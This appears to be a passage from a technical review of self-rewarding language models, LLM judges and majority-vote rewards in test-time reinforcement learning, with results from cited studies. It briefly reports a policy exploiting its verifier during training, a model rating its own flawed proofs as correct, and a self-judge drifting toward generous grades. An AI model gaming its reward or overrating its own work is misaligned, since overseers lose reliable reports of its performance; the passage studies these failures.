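A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, errors among repeated votes of one small model correlated at 0.94 or more, and going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Different models also share errors. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges, all from different laboratories, rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases. With a strict majority vote of five judges, the two policies still lost 85 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals.

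Policies whose judge had a reference answer avoided the loss and refused no questions about these capitals. Such a judge also helped on a question set where word-for-word matching against the answer key rejected 37 to 39 percent of correct answers. The Llama model ended up slightly worse than before training when it was trained with word-for-word matching, but it improved when the judge compared meanings.

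Where no reference exists, Yue and Vance suggest a test before training. The developer has the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop giving those answers.

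## Models that grade their own answers

When Lee and colleagues used one checkpoint as both judge and starting policy, the judge stayed frozen while the policy trained. In self-rewarding training, the judge changes too, because the same model writes the responses and grades them. If training improves the grading, the next round starts with a better reward, but nothing outside the model corrects the grading if it gets worse.

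### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Their loop has seven steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on seed data from people. This consisted of 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, and Yuan and colleagues kept those that ranked the responses as human raters had.
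2. Collect new prompts. A separate, fixed chat model wrote them in the style of the seed data.
3. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current model.
4. Have the same model grade each response out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the score.
5. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if they tie.
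6. Train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).
7. Repeat from step 2, with the new model as both writer and grader.

As in V-STaR, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. It needs no separate reward model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Average response (characters) | Grader's agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
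|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

(The paper counts the seed-trained model as its first iteration, so its three iterations include two rounds of self-rewarding.)

The win rate doubled, but it is itself based on AI judgements, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's across 805 prompts. Responses also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. Human raters favoured the later models too in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers themselves. Training didn't rely entirely on the model's own judgements, since another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round.

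Reasoning hardly improved. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell slightly, and the AlpacaEval gains did not extend to mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the seed prompts contained too few reasoning tasks. The grading scheme may also have contributed, because none of its five points is awarded specifically for correctness.

Most of the grader's improvement came before the loop began. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1 percent without the grading examples and 78.7 percent with them, so the human-derived data supplied 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained overall. These figures come from ranking responses that people wrote, and a grader may do worse on responses it wrote itself.

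### Grading the gradings, and grading single steps

The loop may be weak because nothing trains the grader, and one remedy is to have the model grade its own gradings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) does this with Llama 3 8B. The model grades each response 11 times. It then acts as a meta-judge, comparing pairs of gradings for the response whose scores vary most. DPO trains the model on the preferred and rejected gradings as well as the preferred and rejected responses. To stop responses from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest response with a near-top score as the preferred one.

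After four rounds, the win rate on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 percent. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. There is also little sign that the model became much better at judging responses like its own. On 170 pairs of responses from the starting model, the final grader agreed with GPT-4 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent without the meta-judge and 56 percent before any training. These differences are within the noise, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

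After one round of training, the meta-judge chose the more generous of two gradings 98 percent of the time, up from 63 percent. The grader learned from these choices, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good responses from better ones. The grader and the meta-judge were the same model and shared this bias toward high scores, and adding the second level of grading made it worse.

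Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole solution. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The best candidate becomes the next step and is also paired with the worst for DPO training. Comparing steps seems to be much easier than scoring whole solutions. GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was 0.88 when it compared steps and 0.32 when it scored solutions.

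| Model and unit graded | Average over six maths benchmarks, seed data only | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The advantage of grading steps is less certain for the larger model than the averages suggest, because about four-fifths of its gain comes from eight more correct answers on two competition sets of only 30 and 40 problems. The smaller model's gain is better supported, since it includes 3.8 points on the much larger MATH benchmark.

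Much of the knowledge behind these verdicts came from human labels and a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues first trained a step checker on PRM800K, the set of human-labelled reasoning steps. They used it to pick out good and bad steps, had OpenAI's o1 write judgements of them, and kept about 4,700 on which o1 and the checker agreed, most of them for training. This seed data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57 to 93 percent. The self-rewarding loop made good use of this grader but did not improve it, as its accuracy was 92 percent after three rounds.

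### The argument for self-grading

The case for letting a model grade itself has three premises:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing one.
2. A model therefore checks its answers better than it writes them.
3. Training on its verdicts transfers the difference to its writing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the difference into something measurable. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's responses after its own verdicts have filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy before. For a filter on a single prompt, the gap follows from the purity formula. With p for the share of responses that are right and q for the share that pass,

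$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{q} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{q}$$

So the gap is positive exactly when Youden's index is positive and the model gives both right and wrong answers.

This makes the second premise more precise, because being "better at checking" in the everyday sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for filtering to help. A model that is usually wrong and rejects everything it writes gives mostly correct verdicts, but it has a J of zero, like the safety judge that never flags anything. A model that is right 90 percent of the time, and accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, gives correct verdicts only 79 percent of the time. It checks worse than it writes, but filtering would still raise its accuracy from 90 to 96 percent.

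Small models often fail to meet even this weaker condition. Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from a range of base models. On mathematics, the smallest models, such as Qwen2 0.5B, had a gap of zero or below with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although they got some questions right. When different models wrote and checked the answers, the gap grew with the checker's capability and shrank with the writer's, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A model that grades itself is both writer and checker, so improving it doesn't guarantee a larger gap.

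The third premise held only briefly. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K solutions that the models had generated and filtered themselves. Within two or three rounds, accuracy rose, the gap fell almost to zero, and pass@k fell for large k. The researchers suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them. Part of the early improvement came from two of the models learning the required answer format rather than from the verdicts.

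Whether the first two premises hold depends heavily on the task.

### A sum that the model can recompute

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 398. It can check this answer without multiplying again. Since 24 is divisible by 3, the product must be too, which rules out 398 and would also rule out 418, but not the correct answer, 408. Multiplying again would be no easier than the first time, and the model might make the same mistake. The model had already learned the divisibility rule but didn't use it when sampling the answer.

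An easy check only helps if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested this with 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, which a person or a program can check more easily than solve, mostly by looking for repeated numbers. Among the Qwen2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, benefited from filtering its solutions by its own judgements. Filtering raised the share of correct solutions from about 9 percent to 26 percent. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing.

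He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the models' own verdicts as the reward, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires evaluating a single expression. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and that answer determined the reward. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward based on actual correctness and with an entropy reward, which is higher when the model is more confident in its own text.

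Both models ended with higher accuracy on new puzzles under self-verification than under the entropy reward. The reward's accuracy dipped at around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. It then recovered and settled above 50 percent, while the true success rate kept rising. A reward accuracy of just over 50 percent is weak evidence that the reward tracks correctness, because a grader that accepted everything would reach it once half the solutions were right. The steady rise in true success is more convincing, since a reward with no information about correctness would be unlikely to produce it over a whole run.

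He et al. class this as an external reward because the task has an objective check that takes little compute. But the reward came from the model's own judgement of the arithmetic, not from a program, and the results were sensitive to the wording of the verification prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with one of two prompts and failed with the other. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80. A few lines of code would check Countdown answers better, so the experiment matters more as a sign that self-grading can work on tasks where checking is easy for the model but hard to program.

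### A fact that the model misremembers

A model can't recompute the date of a treaty, so if it has stored the wrong date, it probably checks its answer against the same memory. Song and colleagues' results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, are consistent with this. The largest Qwen2 model they tested got 41 percent right, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than 0.3 points. No Qwen2 model gained as much as 1 point.

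Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) seem to find the opposite in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models could recognise a true statement before they could produce the answer. Recognition also survived later training on other material better than recall did. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference on basketball results from around 2013. It gave the right score for 50 percent of the games, but accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.68.

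The likeliest explanation is where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues made up the incorrect scores, whereas Song and colleagues asked models about answers that the models had produced themselves. A score that GPT-5.4 misremembers is presumably one that also looks right to it. (The models and the way of asking differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

Two other results from Davidson and colleagues suggest the same. When they changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. On such a question TPR and FPR are both 1, so J is zero. They also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 which song had held a given place in the US charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top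 ten. A model's most likely errors are probably confusable in this way. Davidson and colleagues did not train any model on its own verdicts, so it is unknown how much of the 0.68 would remain in a self-rewarding loop.

### A long proof

A proof is wrong if any step is wrong, so a checker needs to find only one flaw to reject it, but finding that flaw can take as much understanding as writing the proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek asked their model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The model tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found mistakes.

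They fixed this by tying the grading to human experts, in three stages:

1. **Train a verifier.** Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance from the expert's score.
2. **Check the verifier's reasons.** A verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to do the same. Its rating then multiplied the verifier's reward.
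3. **Train the proof writer.** It starts as a copy of the verifier and writes a proof followed by its own assessment. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76 percent of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up the other 24 percent.

The weights reward accurate self-assessment. A writer that produces a worthless proof gets 0 if it gives itself full marks and 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. A complete proof gets 1 if the writer grades it as complete and at least 0.76 if not. The self-assessment never decides the reward for the proof itself, so the writer can't raise its reward by grading itself generously. A self-rewarding loop has no such penalty for generous grades.

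As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in the last two rounds. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these reports, and full marks if no reading found a valid flaw. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

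Checking a proof many times helps if each reading has some chance of finding a flaw. With a 5 percent chance per reading, 64 independent readings would miss it only about 4 percent of the time. But readings by one model are not independent. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, every reading will miss it, the proof will get full marks, and the next verifier will learn that such proofs are correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Such checks are the right safeguard as long as the experts can still follow the proofs.

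Human experts also graded the final results, so they don't depend on the model's own judgement. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It acted as its own verifier, reading each candidate proof 64 times and rewriting the best ones over up to 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 readings, and on the others it could usually identify the real flaw in its proof. Because the model did so much searching, the scores don't show how much the expert-trained grading contributed.

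The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a less direct use of outside checks in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own responses using written rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating this grader during training with the model's responses to tasks that have checkable answers, in the hope that a grader kept accurate on mathematics and code will also judge essays better. These checks can correct the grader when it accepts a wrong sum, but not when it prefers a fluent essay to a better one.

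### What the theoretical guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the success of self-rewarding models and cites the Llama 2 experiment as an example. But the reward in its theory is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own response, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. This isn't a grade, because the model never reads the response back or applies any criteria to it.

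An exact update with this reward raises each response's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 398 a probability of 0.5, 408 a probability of 0.375 and 418 a probability of 0.125, and treat each answer as a single response. With a power of 2, one update moves 398 to 0.62 and 408 to 0.35. A second update moves them to 0.76 and 0.24. Although 398 is wrong, its probability keeps rising because it was the most likely answer at the start.

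The main theorem concerns how far this process has gone after T rounds with n samples each. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model is still not nearly certain of its favourite, meaning that it gives its own most probable response a probability of at most 1 − δ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem shows that with high probability

$$F_T \le \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

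Here γ measures the smallest lead of a favourite over its runner-up, c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives its favourite on any prompt, and κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite. The formula doesn't depend on whether the favourite is correct, so a model that became certain of 398 would satisfy the guarantee.

Under Fu and colleagues' own definitions, additional rounds can at most halve the bound, which leaves little room for their conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor starting model. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, as they emphasise, but it is never larger than the constant term beside it, because the minimum in c includes the starting model and so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The constant c also still depends on the starting model's least confident prompt, however many rounds follow.

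The theorem still implies that a confidence reward would help only when the model's most likely response is already right. It doesn't explain the gains of Yuan and colleagues' model, whose reward came from reading a response and scoring it. Such a grader can score 408 above 398 even when the model writes 398 more often, which the log-probability reward can't do.

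## Majority vote as a reward

A majority vote also favours what the model already tends to answer, but it counts final answers instead of whole responses. If many different solutions lead to 408, that answer can win even though each solution is improbable. This technique, called self-consistency, samples several solutions to a question and returns the most frequent final answer. It dates from 2022 and needs no training. When the vote serves as a reward, the winning answer replaces the answer key.

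### When a vote beats a single sample

With enough samples, the vote returns whichever answer the model gives most often. The vote is then almost always right if the model is right on 40 percent of its samples and its wrong answers are scattered, but almost always wrong if 50 percent of the samples agree on one wrong answer. Suppose that the model is right 60 percent of the time on half of a test's questions, and on the other half it is right 20 percent of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. A single sample scores 40 percent on average, and a large vote scores 50 percent because it gains 40 points on the first half and loses 20 on the second.

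The textbook argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters decide independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. If that probability is 0.6, the majority is right 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and 98 percent of the time with 101.

A model that is right on 60 percent of its samples doesn't satisfy the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, because the 60 percent is an average over questions. If the model is always right on 60 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, a vote of any size also scores 60 percent. Samples for one question are independent draws, but they come from the same parameters, so a misconception about that question affects all of them. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly errors coincide across questions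 and found a correlation of 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, whereas the theorem's voters would have a correlation of zero.

More samples can't fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate bad luck in the draw from cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. With two possible answers, n samples and a probability ρ of the right one, the chance that the vote misses the model's most common answer is at most

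$$e^{-2n(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

The chance that the vote misses the model's most common answer shrinks quickly as n grows. But if ρ is below one half, the vote is right only when it misses that answer. When ρ is 0.4, a vote of 15 samples is right about 21 percent of the time, and a vote of 65 samples only about 5 percent.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote to train models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Test-time reinforcement learning works like this:

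1. Sample 64 responses to a question from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answers and take the most frequent one as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the 64 responses for training, to save computing time.
4. Give each of these a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, and take a new vote with the updated policy the next time the question comes up.

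Training ran for 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC (83 questions from US mathematics competitions) and 80 on AIME 2024 (30 questions). The fourth benchmark, GPQA, has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives pass@1 in percent, before and after training on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
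| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not tested |

The gains for the Llama and Mistral models are smaller but more informative, because Qwen models can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The vote did not help when a model started with very little ability on a benchmark. Mistral-Nemo solved almost no AIME problems before or after training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's GPQA score started only 4 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing and fell slightly.

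Part of the improvement on MATH-500 may come from shorter responses rather than better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. Before training, it scored lower on the easiest level (25.9 percent) than on the middle one (36.3 percent), and its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on the easiest level to 71.2 percent, while accuracy on the hardest level rose by only 17 points. The model had probably been failing many easy questions because it kept writing after reaching an answer or hit the token limit before finishing.

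These scores are also on the questions the model trained on, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which models trained on about 14,000 separate problems and their scores were averaged over eight benchmarks. With majority-vote rewards, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 44.9 to 50.2 percent, compared with 53.5 percent when it trained on the true answers. Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 27.3 to 27.8 percent, compared with 31.5 percent with true answers, so majority voting gave it very little of the improvement that true answers did.

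A policy trained on majority-vote labels can become more accurate than its first vote. On AMC, the average accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. This is possible because the labels change as the policy does, and because an update on one question can help with another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* therefore studies whether the vote's errors across whole batches have a shared component.

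### The signal on a single problem

On a single problem, a majority vote grades every sample correctly if the most common answer is right, and rewards a wrong answer if it isn't. Let p be the share of samples that are correct and v the share that give the most common answer.

| Most frequent answer | TPR | FPR | J | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
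| Wrong | 0 | v/(1 − p) | −v/(1 − p) | 1 − p − v |

When the vote is wrong, J is minus the share of wrong samples that hold the winning answer. (If no sample is right, TPR is undefined, and the reward can only move probability from one wrong answer to another.)

If one of 16 samples is right, three share a wrong answer and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer, the majority vote rewards the three. It correctly gives the 12 scattered answers a reward of 0, so 75 percent of its rewards are correct. But its TPR is 0 and its FPR is 3/15, so J is −0.2. GRPO gives the three shared wrong answers an advantage of about +2.08 and every other sample about −0.48, so it pushes against the right answer as hard as against each scattered wrong answer. Giving all 16 samples a reward of 0 would be correct 94 percent of the time and would do no harm, because every advantage would be 0.

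Zuo and colleagues attribute their results on AIME 2024 to the difference between two measures. Label accuracy is the share of questions on which the vote picks the right answer, and reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward they would get if scored against the true answer. At the start of training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy was 37 percent, but reward accuracy was 92 percent. The gap arises because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong, which they call a "Lucky Hit". They suggest that rewards can be more accurate for weaker models, whose errors are more scattered.

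The 16 samples make this explanation unconvincing. Reward accuracy is high for a weak model mostly because nearly all its responses are wrong and nearly all rewards are 0. Only 12.9 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's samples in evaluation were correct, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would have produced a reward accuracy of about 87 percent.

A better explanation, suggested by the paper's figures, is that few samples were right on the questions where the vote was wrong, so the wrong labels suppressed few right answers. The most frequent answer held 16.6 percent of the samples, so the vote rewarded about that share, and 8 percent of samples got the wrong reward. If 12.9 percent of the training samples were right, the vote must have rewarded about 83 percent of the right samples and 7 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.77 over the whole set. This is a rough estimate, because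 training used a higher temperature than evaluation. Most of the right samples must then have been on the 37 percent of questions where the vote was right, and only about 3 percent of samples on the other questions were right.

Scattered errors do help, because they let a right answer win the vote with a small share of the samples and keep J closer to zero when the right answer loses. This protection may not last, since *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that continued training drives the leading answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

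### What the 2026 variants add

GRPO gives each rewarded sample a larger advantage when the majority is weak than when it is strong. If a share f of the samples earns the reward, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 2.08 for three samples in 16 but 0.58 for 12 in 16. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore reward an answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and written with more than average uncertainty. In the 16-sample example, no answer would earn the reward. The right answer, with one sample, would count as rare, so it would avoid the penalty only if the model wrote it with no more than average uncertainty.

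With 32 votes per question, the stricter vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 to 26.9 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for the ordinary vote. With 64 votes, the scores were 22.8 and 19.0 percent. On Minerva, the score with the ordinary vote peaked at 10.8 percent and then fell, the kind of decline that *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) predicts when the majority is wrong. The stricter vote reached 43.1 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse on Minerva with the stricter vote (29.5 percent against 33.5). Yan and colleagues suggest that this model knew too little physics, and that equivalent answers in different forms or precisions split the vote, leaving too few answers above the threshold. Such splits also weaken an ordinary vote, because a right answer in an unusual form earns no reward.

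Du and colleagues take two votes. After the first, they temporarily update a copy of the model to lower the probability of the tokens it was most confident about, then sample again. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two votes, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$. If 398 falls from 50 to 10 percent of the samples while 408 falls only from 37.5 to 30 percent, their scores are 0.17 and 0.33, and 408 becomes the label. On the eight benchmarks, the full method brought Llama 3.2 3B to 31.4 percent, almost matching training with true answers, but on Qwen3-8B-Base it scored only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary vote. Replacing the two-stage label with a plain vote lowered the larger model's average over five benchmarks by just 0.3 points, so the choice of label explains little of the method's performance on that model. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails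 when both votes share a bias.

Rewording the question can also help correct a wrong majority answer. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model paraphrase each question and pools the votes across versions, which can cancel errors that depend on the wording. Qwen3-4B reached 36.7 percent on AIME 2024 with this method, compared with 26.7 percent with the ordinary vote. But the model has the winning answer when it writes the paraphrases, so a wrong vote could influence the new questions. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a related method, Co-Rewarding, which rewards a response only if the model's answer stays the same across rewritten versions of the problem.

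Wang and colleagues leave the label unchanged but make more cautious updates where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the strongest competitor in 24 of 30 settings. It reduces the damage from unlucky draws, but they note that a decisive wrong majority looks as reliable as a right one, and that telling them apart generally requires outside supervision.

Unlike the methods above, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) brings in such supervision. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, five in the best setting. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 percent with this method, compared with 15.8 percent with the ordinary vote. When the verifier could not run code, the score was 18.3 percent,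 so about half of the gain came from having a model check the solutions and half from running the programs. The full gain amounts to only one and a half questions, but the method beat the ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

The verifier was right about only 73 percent of solutions, and giving extra votes to solutions that passed its check worked better than discarding those that failed. The benefit was much clearer on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For these, the verifier translated the solutions into logical constraints for a solver program to check. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5 percent.

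### Votes across different models

Other models can also supply outside information if they make different mistakes. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each question and compared ways of choosing among them. On AIME 2024, the majority answer among the 12 was right for 36.7 percent of questions. A vote among Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solving the question once, picked a right solution for 56.7 percent, which was every question where at least one of the 12 solutions was right. Errors correlated at 0.47 between models from different families and 0.52 within the Qwen family.

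Liu held panel size and average accuracy fixed to test whether the panel won only because some of its members were stronger. Distinct models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. When members differ greatly in strength, though, the panel doesn't beat its best member.

Different models also share some misconceptions. In one kind of GPQA error, every model gave a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks use by default. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME questions, 0.4 percent of MATH-500 and 3 percent of GPQA. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time on MATH-500 but only 77 percent on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, they agreed on a wrong answer 14.3 percent of the time.

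Using another model's vote as a reward is like using an answer key written by that model, with the same drawback where it is wrong. J can be 1 even where the policy's own majority is wrong. In the 16-sample example, a correct outside label would give the single right response an advantage of about +3.87 instead of −0.48. Liu reports that fine-tuning on samples that agreed with such a panel recovered most of the gain from true labels, for policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Co-RL* (2026) trains several models at once, rewarding each for matching the majority answer of another. The models may come from different families or start as copies of one model, in which case they presumably make the same errors at first.

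### Questions with several right answers

A majority vote rewards only one answer, which is a problem when a question has several right answers. Suppose six of 16 samples give one valid answer, four give another, and six are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards only the first six, so TPR is 0.6, FPR is 0 and J is 0.6. Accuracy should therefore rise, but the second valid answer gets the same negative advantage as the errors, and J doesn't show that the policy is losing it.

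Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *MS-TTRL* on puzzles where the model must produce a block structure that matches a given top view. After majority-vote training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a valid structure 99.9 percent of the time, but its 27 samples per puzzle covered only 9 percent of the valid structures on average. Accuracy fell to 22 percent when training rewarded the two most frequent answers instead of only the most frequent, because the second was often wrong. These runs also gave rarer answers larger rewards, which probably made the errors worse.

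Zhang and colleagues replaced the vote with self-grading. The model checks each distinct answer against the puzzle's rules eight times. Answers that nearly always pass earn a reward, with a bonus if they are rare, and uncertain answers earn a reward equal to their pass rate. Coverage rose to 28 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 57 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one, about the same as with true labels. Self-grading suits these puzzles because their rules are explicit.

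On a set of questions asking for numbers with a given property, such as primes within an interval, the smaller model covered 34 percent of the right answers after majority-vote training and 44 percent after self-grading. Before training, it covered more than 44 percent.

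## How votes that add no outside information can correct errors

A plain majority vote uses no answer key, no second model and no program, so it is fair to ask how training on it could correct anything. The sceptical argument has three steps:

1. The reward depends only on the model's own samples.
2. It therefore contains nothing about the truth that the model lacks.
3. Training on it therefore cannot correct the model.

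The first step holds for a plain vote, apart from the rules for reading and comparing final answers. The second follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Nothing calculated from the samples can contain more information about the right answer than the parameters that produced them. But the third step doesn't follow, because a model can have information that it doesn't use in its individual answers.

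When a model is right on 40 percent of its samples and its errors are spread across many different answers, a single answer is usually wrong but the vote is almost always right. Training on the vote makes the model give the right answer on the first attempt. Similarly, a person who works out a long sum several times and remembers the most frequent result gets no outside information, but will answer more reliably next time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) bases its training method on the vote's advantage in accuracy over a single sample, and predicts that the vote will be a useful signal as long as it has that advantage.

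When a model trains on one question in isolation, training can bring its single answers up to the level of the majority vote but generally can't improve the vote itself. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding it for confidence in its own text. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer that the model already preferred, right or wrong. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

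However, training on many questions can improve the vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes for the MATH-500 questions, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, also found that training made the vote more accurate. They give a frozen copy of the model a solution that reaches the majority answer, then train the model to imitate that copy token by token. The trained model solved some problems it had failed in 32 attempts before training. It may already have been able to solve them, since a model with a 2 percent chance of success fails 32 times in a row about half the time. But a more accurate vote means some majorities changed from wrong to right, which the narrower claim rules out.

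### Adding up the updates from many questions

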